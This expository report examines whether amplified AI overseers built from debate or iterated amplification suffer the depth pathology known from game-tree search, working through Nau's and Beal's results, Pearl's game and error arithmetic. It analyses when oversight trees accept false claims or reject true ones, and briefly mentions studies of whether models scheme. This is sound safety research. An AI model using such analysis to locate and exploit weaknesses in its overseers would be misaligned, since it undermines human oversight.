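# When more deliberation makes an amplified overseer's judgments worse

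## How an overseer's verdict is built from smaller judgments

An amplified overseer is a judge who answers hard questions by combining many smaller judgments, some from people and some from AI models. AI safety researchers have proposed such overseers for work that no person could check alone. They expect an overseer who splits a question more finely, or follows an argument further, to get more answers right. Similarly, game-playing programs usually choose better moves when they look further ahead, but in the early 1980s Dana Nau and D. F. Beal independently found games in which they choose worse ones. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) later examined which conditions cause this. The effect has several names, including lookahead pathology and game-tree pathology. This report uses "depth pathology" to mean that deeper search makes decisions less accurate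 on average, unless it reaches the end of the tree. Whether amplified overseers have the same problem is an open question.

### Why a person's judgment needs amplifying

Part of the difficulty is the volume of output to review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more. They expect the quantity of output to overwhelm human reviewers long before experts become unable to understand it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, observe that each new generation of models also gives overseers longer and more complex outputs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that reviewing the finished output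 of AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, does not reliably catch the errors.

Other work is short enough to read in full but still easy to misjudge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about its successor is such a task. If developers train an AI on human approval of its answers to such questions, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) had already described tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network. No single person can take in all the relevant information, and the long-run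 results arrive too slowly for anyone to learn much from them.

### The tree of questions

Suppose a town councillor receives a hundred-page report concluding that the town's water is safe, and has one evening to accept or reject it. The councillor cannot check the whole report but can split the question into four. Did the surveyors take samples in the right places? Did the laboratory measure them properly? Are the legal limits in the report current? Does the chapter on old pipes hold up? Each question splits again into four specific claims, and sixteen assistants each check one claim against its source and answer yes or no. Their answers determine the answers to the four questions, which in turn determine whether the councillor accepts the report.

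The result is a tree with the original question at the top. A leaf judgment is a direct judgment on a question that nobody breaks down further; here the leaf judgments are the assistants' sixteen answers. Depth is the number of steps from the original question down to a leaf judgment, here two. The branching factor is the number of subquestions each question is split into, here four. A tree with branching factor b and depth d has b^d leaf judgments, so one more level would take the councillor from 16 to 64.

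The overseer also needs a combination rule, which turns the answers below each point into the answer at that point. The same leaf judgments can lead to different verdicts under different rules. Suppose fifteen of the sixteen assistants answer yes. If every claim has to hold for a chapter to hold, and every chapter for the report, the single "no" makes the report fail. If the councillor takes a majority vote at each point, the report passes easily. If the councillor averages the answers, the result is 15/16, or about 0.94, and somebody still has to decide whether that is good enough for drinking water.

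Working systems produce less regular trees. In the experiments of *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI model split each item into 8.86 subtasks on average and passed a fifth of them to people. For factual questions that need several lookups in a row, it averaged only 4.87 subtasks but passed nearly half to people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the general method as splitting a task until a person can reliably oversee each part. Its early example is a system that summarised whole books using a model that could read only about 1,500 words at a time. The method assumes that such parts exist, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that some subtasks will remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree. They argue that splitting still helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question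 how far this is true of AI safety research.

### Iterated amplification and debate

Two proposals from 2018 show what an overseer might do with such a tree. One, iterated amplification, starts with a person, H, and an AI assistant, X, which at first answers at random. H takes a question, puts subquestions to copies of X, and composes an answer from the replies. Christiano and colleagues then train X to predict the team's answers directly, without the consultation. H then consults copies of the improved X, and the cycle repeats. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that one model imitates a person doing small tasks, the next imitates a person directing copies of the first, and eventually a single model stands in for a very large tree. In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written algorithm took the place of H, and the questions were puzzles with exact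 answers. One was to find where an element ends up after 2k applications of a given shuffle, which H could split into k applications followed by k more. Questions at the bottom of the tree always received the correct answer, so the experiments didn't test the effect of faulty judgments there, but accuracy did fall slightly from one level to the next.

In debate, the judge makes only one leaf judgment, at the end of a single path through the tree. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AIs each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks as the winner the one that gave the most true, useful information. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, the first AI proposes Alaska and the second Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport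 takes only two weeks. The full tree contains every point and every reply to it, and the path taken is good evidence about the rest only if both debaters choose their moves well. The proposal therefore rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Later theoretical work has examined whether that claim holds when an argument is too long for either debater to find the flaw. Irving and colleagues note that their mathematical model assumes judges who are limited but make no errors.

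### Minimax search and what it has in common with oversight

A program that plays chess also works on a tree, whose points are positions and whose branches are moves. It usually cannot follow the game to its end, so it stops at some depth and applies an evaluator, a formula that estimates how good a position is for the program. Minimax is the rule that carries these estimates back up. The program assumes that it will choose the move with the highest value at its own turns and that its opponent will choose the lowest. If V(n, d) is the value of position n after a search of depth d, then:

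- V(n, 0) = the evaluator's estimate for n
- V(n, d) = the largest V(m, d − 1) among the positions m one move on, if it is the program's turn
- V(n, d) = the smallest V(m, d − 1) among them, if it is the opponent's turn

A finished game keeps its true value at any depth.

*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) gives a small example. The program can move to B or to C. From B the opponent can reach positions that the evaluator scores at −5 and 2, and from C positions that it scores at 3 and 1. The opponent would choose the −5 from B and the 1 from C, so B is worth −5, C is worth 1, and the program plays C. If the evaluator mistakenly scores the 3 as 30, the program still plays C, because the opponent would still choose the 1. If it mistakenly scores the −5 as 4, B is worth 2, so the program plays B and the opponent moves to the misjudged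 position. The effect of an error therefore depends on which position is misjudged and on the rule used to combine the scores.

The two kinds of tree line up as follows.

| Game search | Oversight |
|---|---|
| Position | Question or claim |
| Legal moves | Subquestions, or possible replies in a debate |
| Evaluator at the depth limit | Judge who makes the leaf judgments |
| Maximum and minimum | Combination rule |
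| Finished game | Question that someone can settle beyond doubt |

In Irving and colleagues' test of debate, the judge did the same job as a chess program's evaluator. The judge was a simple image classifier, and the task was to identify handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, claimed different digits, and took turns showing the judge one pixel at a time. A standard game-tree search chose each pixel by running 10,000 trial continuations and using the judge to score the final position of each. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. After a six-pixel debate, the debater claiming the right digit won 88.9% of the time.

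*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* compares amplification to the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which picks each move with 1,600 steps of search and trains a network to predict the result of the search. A better network makes the search stronger, much as a better X improves the team that X is learning to imitate. But the rules of Go determine who won, whereas Christiano and colleagues stress that in amplification the only standard of a good answer is how H chooses to split questions and combine replies.

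Nobody seems to have applied the theorems about game trees directly to an amplified overseer, so any result carried over from game search is an inference by analogy, and its assumptions need checking. The assumption that leaf judgments are no more accurate in a deeper tree looks doubtful. A chess program evaluates much the same kind of position at depth eight as at depth four, but an overseer splits a question to reach easier ones. If leaf judgments become more accurate as the tree deepens, an overseer may escape a pathology that afflicts game programs. Debate may have a separate difficulty, because a finished game of Go has a definite winner, while a finished debate has only the judge's opinion unless anyone can verify the last statement.

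The analogy suggests three things to measure. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reports that Nau and colleagues found depth pathology most pronounced where the branching factor is high, where nearby positions differ in value, and where the evaluator has low granularity, meaning that it can give only a few distinct values. A judge who can answer only "true" or "false" has the lowest useful granularity.

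### What "worse" can mean

Decision accuracy is how often the best option gets chosen, which is separate from how accurate the estimates are. Zuckerman and colleagues report that the 2010 study measured pathology by dividing the share of correct decisions at one depth by the share one level deeper, so a result above 1 means the extra level made decisions worse. Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, in *Search versus Knowledge*, studied the chess endgame of king and rook against king, for which a database gives the exact number of moves to mate. They added random noise to those numbers and ran minimax search on the noisy versions. The search pushed the estimates away from the truth in one consistent direction, yet with moderate noise the program played better as it searched deeper, up to a limit. The bias shifted the estimates for all the moves by about the same amount, so their order stayed mostly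 intact. This kind of error is harmless for an overseer who only has to pick the better of two plans, but it could be disastrous for one who has to say whether a risk is below one in a thousand.

A yes-or-no verdict can be wrong in two ways. False acceptance is judging a false claim true, and false rejection is judging a true claim false. Luštrek's *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model* makes the same division for games, between losses mistaken for wins and wins mistaken for losses. If k is the share of lost positions, p the chance of mistaking a loss for a win and q the chance of the opposite mistake, the overall error is pk + q(1 − k). The formula also applies to an overseer, with k as the share of false claims, p as the false acceptance rate and q as the false rejection rate. If 5% of claims are false, and more deliberation cuts false rejections from 20% to 10% but raises false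 acceptances from 10% to 30%, the overall error falls from 19.5% to 11% even though the overseer accepts three times as many false claims.

Something like this has happened with real overseers. Shi and colleagues compared people who judged AI outputs unaided with people who had AI help, either a list of candidate answers or a question already split into subtasks. Across all tasks, accuracy was 62.5% unaided and 64.5% with splitting. On detailed plans that were unsafe, it was 89.7% unaided, 84.9% with splitting and 81.2% with the list. On safe plans, accuracy was higher with help. These comparisons between groups of ratings do not establish that the help caused the differences, but an average over all the plans would have hidden the lower accuracy on unsafe ones.

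### Similar values and shared errors

A tree's value similarity is easy to confuse with its error correlation. Value similarity is the tendency of neighbouring positions or subquestions to have similar true values. If a careful chemist wrote one chapter of the water report and a careless one wrote another, most claims in the first chapter will be true and many in the second will be false, whoever checks them. Error correlation is the tendency of different judgments to be wrong together. If all sixteen assistants look up the legal limits in the same outdated table, they will misjudge the same claims, however true and false claims are spread through the report.

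Researchers studying games have focused most on value similarity, the tendency of positions one move apart to be about equally strong. Nau (1983) suggested that this similarity makes pathology less likely and may be why it does not occur in chess. Luštrek compared the chess program Crafty's scores for 450,000 positions with its scores for the positions one move later, and found that the differences clustered around zero. But the scores are Crafty's own estimates, so two neighbouring positions may get similar scores either because they are equally good or because Crafty makes the same mistake about both.

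In AI oversight, correlated errors are the greater worry. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each giving evidence that a new model is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). Together the papers make scheming look very unlikely if they are independent, but they are much weaker evidence if they all rest on the same unproven theory of how models behave. Shi and colleagues measured how much errors overlap, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). They found an overlap of 0.60 between two AI models and 0.41 between people and models, so a second model is a less independent check than a person.

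Suppose each leaf judgment is wrong 10% of the time, and two different moves both win from a given position. Under the maximum rule, the program misses the win only if it misjudges both moves, which happens 1% of the time if the errors are independent and 10% of the time if they always coincide. Value similarity makes positions with two winning moves more common, but error correlation reduces the protection that the second winning move provides. Under a rule that requires every part of a claim to hold, shared errors instead make false rejections less common. A true claim with two parts is wrongly rejected 19% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 10% of the time if they always coincide.

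## Pearl's board-splitting game, where deeper search plays worse

Until the late 1970s, researchers assumed that programs make better decisions when they look further ahead. Chess and checkers programs gave them good reason to, but they had no theory explaining why. Nau's doctoral thesis at Duke University, *Quality of Decision Versus Depth of Search on Game Trees* (1979), showed that the assumption can fail.

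*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) summarizes a theorem about infinite, perfectly regular trees in which every position is a win for one side or the other. Wherever the choice of move matters, the player has m good moves and n bad ones, and the evaluator makes errors independently and at the same rate everywhere. As the search gets deeper, it increasingly gives every move the same value, so the program has to pick at random, and its chance of choosing a good move approaches m/(m + n). The theorem holds for almost every evaluator of this kind and for all but finitely many values of m and n. It also covers finite games cut from such trees, as long as the search stops before the end of the game.

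Donald Beal reached a similar result while trying to improve a chess program. Beal set out to calculate how much more reliable a searched value is than a direct evaluation, and found that each level of search made it slightly less reliable. In *The Nature of Minimax Search* (1999), Beal reproduces the 1980 analysis in edited form, calls the result disappointing, and lists six possible explanations. One is that two values (win and loss) may be too few, and another is that an evaluator's errors may depend on the true values of the positions.

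Nau and Beal both analysed abstract trees, so their results left open whether the same thing would happen in a game with actual rules and an evaluator that a sensible programmer might choose.

### The rules and the evaluator

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, invented a simple game for studying how efficiently programs search. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, used it to look for pathology. The board is a square grid, and each square independently receives a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise. The first player cuts the board into left and right halves and discards one. The second player cuts the remainder into top and bottom halves and discards one. They take turns until a single square remains. The player who moved last wins if it holds a 1 and loses if it holds a 0. A board of 32 by 32 squares lasts ten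 moves. In the general version, each player cuts the board into b pieces and keeps one, so b is the branching factor.

The value of p has to be right, or the game is hardly worth playing. Suppose that a share x of the squares are ones. One move before the end, the last player chooses among b squares and loses only if all of them are zeros, which has probability (1 − x)^b. Two moves before the end, the opponent chooses among b boards, and the last player wins only if every one of them is a win for the last player. If x satisfies the equation

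(1 − x)^b = x

then the last player wins a share 1 − x of the positions at the first of these stages and a share (1 − x)^b, which is x again, at the second. The same two proportions then repeat all the way up the tree. For two branches the solution is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. Even a small departure from it makes long games lopsided: at p = 0.4, the last player has a forced win in more than 99% of twenty-move games. Nau therefore set p at the balance point.

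The obvious evaluator for this game counts the ones on the remaining board. Nau notes that more ones make a forced win for the last player more likely, but the count ignores where they are. Suppose four squares remain, two of them are ones, and the opponent is to move. The evaluator scores this board 2 wherever the ones are. If they are side by side in the top row, each column contains a one, so the last player wins whichever column the opponent keeps. If they are in the same column, the opponent keeps the other column and wins.

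### Results at different depths

Nau calculated the chance of choosing the correct move at every search depth in games with two moves per position. The calculation covered only positions where one move wins and the other loses, so a coin toss would be right half the time.

| Search depth | 7 moves from the end | 10 moves from the end | 15 moves from the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.675 | 0.588 |
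| 2 | 0.769 | 0.666 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.773 | 0.663 | 0.574 |
| 4 | 0.790 | 0.658 | 0.568 |
| 5 | 0.806 | 0.658 | 0.563 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.650 | 0.559 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.656 | 0.555 |
| 8 | – | 0.581 | 0.552 |
| 9 | – | 1 | 0.546 |
| 13 | – | – | 0.501 |

Deeper search helps seven moves from the end. Ten moves from the end, however, the chance of a correct choice falls from 0.675 at depth 1 to 0.650 at depth 6 and 0.581 at depth 8. It rises to 1 at depth 9, because the search then reaches boards of two squares, where any square containing a 1 means that the last player wins. The decline up to depth 6 is only 2.5 percentage points, but a depth-6 search evaluates 64 boards, compared with two at depth 1.

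Nau calculated these figures exactly and checked them by simulating 3,200 random boards for each length of game from 3 to 14 moves. The simulated chances came within 4% of the calculated ones. He stopped the exact calculations at 15 moves because the computation grew so quickly. The 16-move case had run for about 48 hours on a VAX minicomputer when the system crashed.

Nau's evaluator for Pearl's game becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game. A one-move search with it picks the right move 59% of the time when 15 moves remain, 67% with ten, 85% with five and 95% with three. A depth-8 search from ten moves out therefore uses much better evaluations than a depth-1 search, but still makes worse choices. Such improvement doesn't prevent pathology by itself, although some readers of the earlier work had suggested that it is why chess programs escape the problem.

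### How one position can add to the error

Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, traced the problem to one kind of position. Suppose the program is to move and has two moves. Its evaluator returns only "win" or "loss", and is wrong with probability e, independently for each position. After a search of depth 1, the program takes the maximum of the two results. The chance that it misjudges its own position depends on what the two moves really lead to:

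- If both moves win, the program is wrong only if the evaluator misjudges both of them, which has probability e².
- If one move wins, the program is wrong only if the evaluator misjudges the winning move and gets the losing one right, which has probability e(1 − e).
- If neither move wins, the program is wrong if the evaluator misjudges either of them, which has probability 1 − (1 − e)².

With e = 0.1, these come to 1%, 9% and 19%. Evaluating the position directly would be wrong 10% of the time, so search reduces the error in the first two cases and nearly doubles it in the third. The maximum rule judges a position to be won if any move is evaluated as a win. One correct evaluation of a winning move is therefore enough to judge a won position correctly, but any single mistake makes the judgment of a lost position wrong.

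Any game worth playing must have such positions because, as Zuckerman and colleagues point out, the same side would always win without them. They also occur at every second level of any winning line, since a winning move leaves the opponent to move in a lost position. A single false result there misleads the minimum rule just as easily.

Deeper search does not always do worse in lost positions, though. If each of the program's two moves allows the opponent two winning replies, a search of depth 2 misjudges each move with probability only e². The error at the top is then 1 − (1 − e²)², or about 2% for e = 0.1. Whether depth helps overall depends on how often each kind of position occurs.

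In the two-branch version of Pearl's game, the player to move has two winning moves in 14.6% of positions, one in 47.2% and none in 38.2%. With e = 0.1, the average error after one level of search is

0.146 × 1% + 0.472 × 9% + 0.382 × 19% ≈ 11.7%

compared with 10% without search. Beal's analysis from 1980 gives the same kind of growth for any branching factor, provided that errors are rare. If k is the share of positions that are lost for the player to move, each level of search multiplies the error by bk/(1 − k), and k turns out to be the solution of the same equation as before, (1 − k)^b = k. The multiplier is 1.24 for two branches, 1.62 for five and 1.97 for ten. Ten levels of two-way branching would raise an error of 1% to about 8%.

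In this simple setting, how often the program misjudges positions is closely linked to how often it chooses badly. When one move wins and the other loses, the program chooses wrongly if it misjudges both. If it misjudges exactly one, the two tie and it chooses wrongly half the time. The chance of a wrong choice is therefore the average of the error rates for the two moves. If an evaluator for Pearl's game is wrong 10% of the time at every depth, working up the tree level by level gives a 90.0% chance of a correct choice at depth 1, 86.9% at depth 2, 86.0% at depth 3, 82.0% at depth 4 and 81.0% at depth 5. Wilson and colleagues tried an evaluator with this error rate on 10,000 random boards, with two branches and with three, and minimax again chose worse as it searched deeper.

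Their arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, which they regard as a weakness. In a real game, an evaluator that misjudges one position will probably misjudge the positions that follow from it too.

An amplified overseer can have the same problem without an opponent. Suppose the councillor's water report passes only if all sixteen claims in it hold. If every claim is true and each assistant is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the councillor rejects the report with probability 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%. One more level of splitting makes 64 claims, and the chance of rejecting a true report exceeds 99%. The councillor rarely accepts a false report. If one of the sixteen claims is false, the report passes only if the assistant checking that claim is wrong and the other fifteen are right, which happens 2% of the time. This is an inference from the game results, and it assumes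 that the assistants find the smaller claims no easier to judge. The councillor also applies the same rule at every level, so errors accumulate as false rejections, whereas minimax alternates between the maximum and the minimum, which push the result in opposite directions.

### Ties and the branching factor

The sharp drop at depth 8, ten moves from the end, comes from ties. At that depth the search stops at boards of four squares, which can score only 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. About 49% of them score 2 or more, and about 16% score 3 or more. The reasoning that produced the balance point for wins also applies to these shares. As minimax carries the scores up the tree, the share of positions scoring at least 2 rises towards 100%, because 49% is above the balance point of 38.2%, and the share scoring at least 3 falls towards zero, because 16% is below it. Seven levels up, where the program chooses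 between two moves, about 94% of positions score exactly 2, so the winning move and the losing move usually tie. Fifteen moves from the end, a search of depth 13 stops at boards of the same size, and minimax flattens the scores over five more levels. That search chooses correctly 50.1% of the time.

Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, proved that with enough branches such ties become unavoidable. The theorem has three conditions:

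1. Every position has exactly b moves, and the game does not end anywhere within the depth searched.
2. Every position, however bad, has at least some fixed probability c of receiving the evaluator's highest score.
3. The scores of other positions at the same level have only a limited influence on this. Whatever those scores are, they cannot reduce a position's chance of the highest score by more than some fixed factor. Nau calls this factor the dependence bound and writes it as p (it has nothing to do with the share of ones on Pearl's board).

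Let w(b) be the balance point for b branches. If c/p is greater than w(b), the probability that all the moves receive the same value approaches 1 as the search gets deeper. The balance point falls as branches are added, from 0.382 for two to 0.165 for ten and 0.056 for fifty, and tends to zero. So for any given c and p, a high enough branching factor causes the pathology.

The convergence can be very fast. Suppose there are ten branches, the scores are independent (so that p is practically 1), and every position has at least a 20% chance of the highest score. Let s be a lower bound on the chance that a position ends up with the extreme value. It starts at 0.2, and each level up the tree replaces it alternately with 1 − (1 − s)^10 and s^10, so s becomes 0.89, 0.32, 0.98, 0.81 and then almost exactly 1. The probability that all ten moves tie is at least 32% at depth 2, 81% at depth 4 and 99.9999%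 at depth 6.

Pearl's game violates the second condition, because a board gets the highest possible score only if every square favours the same player, who then can't lose. The pathology still appeared when Nau simulated the game with more branches. Five moves from the end with two branches, deeper search raised the share of correct choices from 0.842 at depth 1 to 0.891 at depth 3. With six branches, the share fell from 0.675 to 0.638. Six moves from the end with six branches, it fell from 0.619 at depth 1 to 0.565 at depth 4. The conditions are therefore sufficient for pathology but not necessary. The third condition seems to matter most. Pearl's game satisfies it, while a variant in which neighbouring positions have similar values violates it and showed no pathology at any branching factor Nau tried.

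A simple hypothetical overseer would meet all three conditions. Suppose its judges answer only "true" or "false" and are wrong 10% of the time in each direction. Every claim then has at least a 10% chance of getting either answer, so c is 0.1. If the judges' errors are independent, the theorem applies when there are 22 or more branches. This is again an inference, and it holds only if the tree alternates between "at least one reply must succeed" and "every reply must fail". A full tree of arguments and counterarguments alternates this way, but the councillor's tree does not. c must also stay at 0.1 however deep the tree goes. If splitting a question leads to claims so simple that judges almost never get them wrong, c falls towards zero and the theorem no longer applies.

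### How fast the evaluator would have to improve

Nau's evaluator improved towards the end of the game, but evidently too slowly to prevent pathology. According to Nau, Pearl worked out in 1983 that, for a certain class of games and a wide range of evaluators, the evaluator's error must fall by more than half with each additional level of search to prevent it.

The threshold depends on the model. In Beal's, where errors are rare and each level multiplies them by a fixed factor, deeper search neither helps nor hurts if the evaluator's error falls by 19% per level with two branches, 49% with ten and 58% with twenty. In Pearl's game, the evaluator's wrong choices at depth 1 become only 8% less common between ten moves from the end and nine, 17% between seven and six, 23% between six and five, and 46% between four and three. The improvement passes Beal's two-branch threshold of 19% at about the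 point where Nau found that deeper search starts to help. The match may be partly coincidence, since Beal assumed rare errors and this evaluator is wrong about a third of the time with ten moves to go.

Pearl thought the lesson went well beyond this game. Kaindl, in *Minimaxing*, quotes Pearl as saying that "error amplification due to minimaxing is an established fact" and that in common games other processes merely mask it. Nau had likewise suspected that most game trees have an underlying tendency to pathology, which other factors usually override. Kaindl disputes how widely Pearl's calculation applies, because it treats the values of different positions as independent. In Pearl's game, the values of positions at the same level are independent, because each square gets its number at random, so the calculation is sound there. Kaindl considers the assumption unrealistic for a game like chess,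 where a move changes little on the board and both the values and the evaluator's mistakes carry over from one position to the next.

For an overseer, Pearl's question becomes how much easier the subquestions have to be. Suppose judges are wrong 10% of the time when they consider a claim directly, and the overseer instead splits the claim into four parts that must all hold. If the claim is true and the errors are independent, splitting does better only if judges are wrong about each part less than 2.6% of the time. An error rate of 5% per part, half the original rate, would raise the chance of rejecting a true claim to 18.5%. If the judges' errors always coincided, any error rate below 10% per part would be enough, though only for true claims.

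## Chess, Kalah and sliding puzzles, where depth usually helps

Chess programs showed no sign of depth pathology. In 1982 Ken Thompson published the results of a tournament between six versions of the chess program BELLE, which Kaindl reproduces in *Minimaxing Theory and Practice*. All six used the same evaluator, but they looked from three to eight moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. Their ratings rose with depth from 1091 to 2320, or about 250 points for each extra move. A player rated 250 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80%. The eight-move version beat the seven-move version by 16½ games to 3½.

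Theorists therefore had to find what their models had left out. Most of their proposed explanations can be tested by adding one feature of real games to a pathological tree and seeing whether the pathology disappears.

### A version of Pearl's game that changes gradually

A chess player who is a queen ahead will usually still be ahead after the next move. In Pearl's board-splitting game, by contrast, the values in one half of a board are independent of those in the other. Nau suspected that this difference mattered, and invented a variant to test it. The variant has the same board, moves and evaluator as Pearl's game, but assigns the squares' values differently. Each branch of the game tree receives +1 or −1 at random. A position's strength is the sum of the numbers along the path from the start of the game, and a final square holds a 1 if its sum is positive. Two positions reached by different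 moves from the same position share every term of the sum except the last, so they are usually about equally strong. Nau called these incremental games and simulated 3,200 of them for each game length.

The table compares the two games with 14 moves to go and two moves per position. As before, it covers only positions where one move wins and the other loses.

| Search depth | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
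|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.601 | 0.877 |
| 4 | 0.580 | 0.922 |
| 8 | 0.562 | 0.959 |
| 12 | 0.501 | 0.981 |

In Pearl's game, a search of depth 12 does no better than chance, but in the incremental game the same search reduces wrong choices from 12.3% to 1.9%. Nau found no pathology in incremental games of any length he tried.

The comparison is imperfect because, as Kaindl points out, the evaluator is also much more accurate in the incremental game. However, its accuracy hardly improves as the game goes on. A one-move search is right 87.7% of the time with 14 moves left and 88.2% with eight left. A depth-7 search with 14 moves left evaluates the same kind of board as the one-move search with eight left, but is right 95.4% of the time. Most of the gain must therefore come from how minimax combines the evaluations.

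### How similar values reduce errors

An extreme case shows how value similarity can help. Suppose every position has two moves that lead to the same result, so a won position has two winning moves and a lost position has none. Half the positions are lost, and the evaluator is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. After one level of search, the program misjudges won positions 1% of the time and lost positions 19% of the time, so the average is still 10%. At the next level up, where the opponent chooses, it misjudges positions the opponent wins 3.6% of the time (0.19²) and those the opponent loses 2.0% of the time (1 − 0.99²), which lowers the average to 2.8%.

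Nobody would play such a game, since the choice of move never matters, but real games may contain many positions where the choice makes no difference. Beal added such positions to his model in 1982. According to Kaindl, Beal then examined a complete database of the king and pawn against king endgame and concluded that it had enough of these positions for search to help.

The calculation depends on the errors being independent. If the evaluator's errors on neighbouring positions always occurred together, the error rate would stay at 10% at any search depth.

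Pearl doubted that chess positions are similar enough for this, because one sufficiently stupid move can ruin almost any position, however strong. Kaindl replied that a program examining every legal move already spends most of its time on stupid moves, so most of the positions where it stops are too one-sided for one more blunder to change who is winning.

### Games that end early

Pearl preferred another explanation for why depth helps in chess. Every line of play in his game has the same length, whereas a chess player can blunder into checkmate at almost any point. Deeper search finds more of these early endings. A program can evaluate them without error, and it can judge the positions just before them more reliably than other positions.

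Beal's 1980 model gives a rough idea of how many finished positions a game would need for deeper search to reduce the error. With two branches per position and rare errors, each level of search multiplies the error by 1.24. If a share t of the positions at every level are finished games, with wins and losses in the usual proportions, the multiplier becomes 1.24 × (1 − t), which is less than 1 only if t is above 19%. With ten branches, t would have to be above 49%.

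Chess programs encounter far fewer finished games than that. Statistics from the program MERLIN at the fourth World Computer Chess Championship suggest that checkmates and stalemates usually make up less than 0.1% of the positions in a search, and seldom as much as 1%. Kaindl adds that deeper search is very useful even when it reaches no finished games. Early endings can eliminate pathology in a model, but they are too rare in chess to be the main reason depth helps there.

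They could matter more to an amplified overseer, who can settle some questions beyond doubt by looking up a quotation or rerunning a calculation. In some trees, a fifth of the questions could plausibly be of this kind. This is an inference from Beal's model, so it assumes a tree in which arguments and counterarguments alternate.

### Positions reachable by several paths

Nau also changed Pearl's game so that players could reach the same position by different moves, and the pathology disappeared. As Kaindl describes it, two positions that follow from the same position then share many of their next positions, so their true values are similar. Their errors should also be similar, because one misjudged position further down affects both scores. An error that raises both scores equally does no harm when the program compares the two moves. Zuckerman and colleagues report that Nau, Luštrek and others,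 in their 2010 study of lookahead, treat this explanation as a special case of value similarity.

### Finer scores and more realistic errors

The explanations so far rely on adding something to the structure of the game. In 2005, Mitja Luštrek, Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams removed the pathology by changing only the values and the errors. Beal's model has two values, win and loss, and a fixed chance of mistaking one for the other. Their model gives each position a real-number value and adds random noise of the same size at every depth. In *Pathology in heuristic search*, Luštrek describes the two models as otherwise equivalent. Neighbouring positions have independent values in both, but only Beal's model is pathological.

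Some positions are easier to misjudge than others. If the position at the top of the tree is roughly balanced, nearby positions are too, and a little noise can make a narrow loss look like a win. Positions further down may be clearly won or lost, and the same noise seldom reverses those. So if every score is converted to "win" or "loss", the evaluator makes fewer mistakes at greater depth, even though the noise has not changed.

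When the noise is small, we can calculate how much rarer misjudged positions become further down the tree. Each maximum or minimum brings the true values closer together, so positions nearer the top crowd around the line between winning and losing. The share close enough to that line to be misjudged falls by 19% with each level down if each position has two branches, and by 49% if it has ten. These are exactly the rates at which deeper search breaks even in Beal's model, so the realistic errors cancel the growth in error that Beal found.

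Luštrek also explains why search reduces error rather than leaving it unchanged. Suppose the program has two moves whose true values are 5 and 4, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The position is worth 5, because the program will choose the better move. The four possible pairs of estimates are 7 and 6, 7 and 2, 3 and 6, and 3 and 2, and their maximums are 7, 7, 6 and 3. The average size of the error is 1.75, compared with 2 for a single estimate. It is lower because in the third pair the better move is underrated but the other is overrated, so the maximum is off by only 1. The same thing happens at each further level.

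This protection depends on having enough different scores. Minimax tends to eliminate the highest and lowest scores, so a program that starts with only a few may have two left after a few levels, which brings back Beal's problem. *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih* (Luštrek, 2007) found that a high branching factor speeds up this loss and value similarity slows it down.

Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues (2007), in *Pathology in Minimax Searching*, measured how many scores are enough. They generated 10,000 random trees for each measurement, with values between 0 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and compared searches of depth 5 and depth 1. When neighbouring values were independent, the two depths did equally well at the following granularities:

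| Branching factor | Number of different scores |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 23 |
| 7 | 39 |
| 9 | 85 |

Below these numbers, the deeper search made more mistakes. A judge who marks arguments from 0 to 10 has eleven possible scores, which is just enough for two branches in this model but far too few for nine. Marking out of 100 would help only if the judge could tell 62 from 63.

Kaluža and colleagues also tested trees in which neighbouring nodes had similar values. In one design, some pathology remained even at the highest similarity. In another, it disappeared at low branching factors but not at high ones. So similarity between values makes pathology less likely but does not rule it out. Kaindl argued in 1988 that pathology requires either the true values or the evaluator's errors to be independent. These results are consistent with that claim, because the evaluator's errors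 were still independent.

### Kaindl's objection to the models

Kaindl attributed pathology to unrealistic assumptions such as independence, and thought researchers should instead be asking why deeper search helps so much. Incremental games improve only modestly with deeper search, so value similarity could hardly account for the 250 points BELLE gained per move of added depth.

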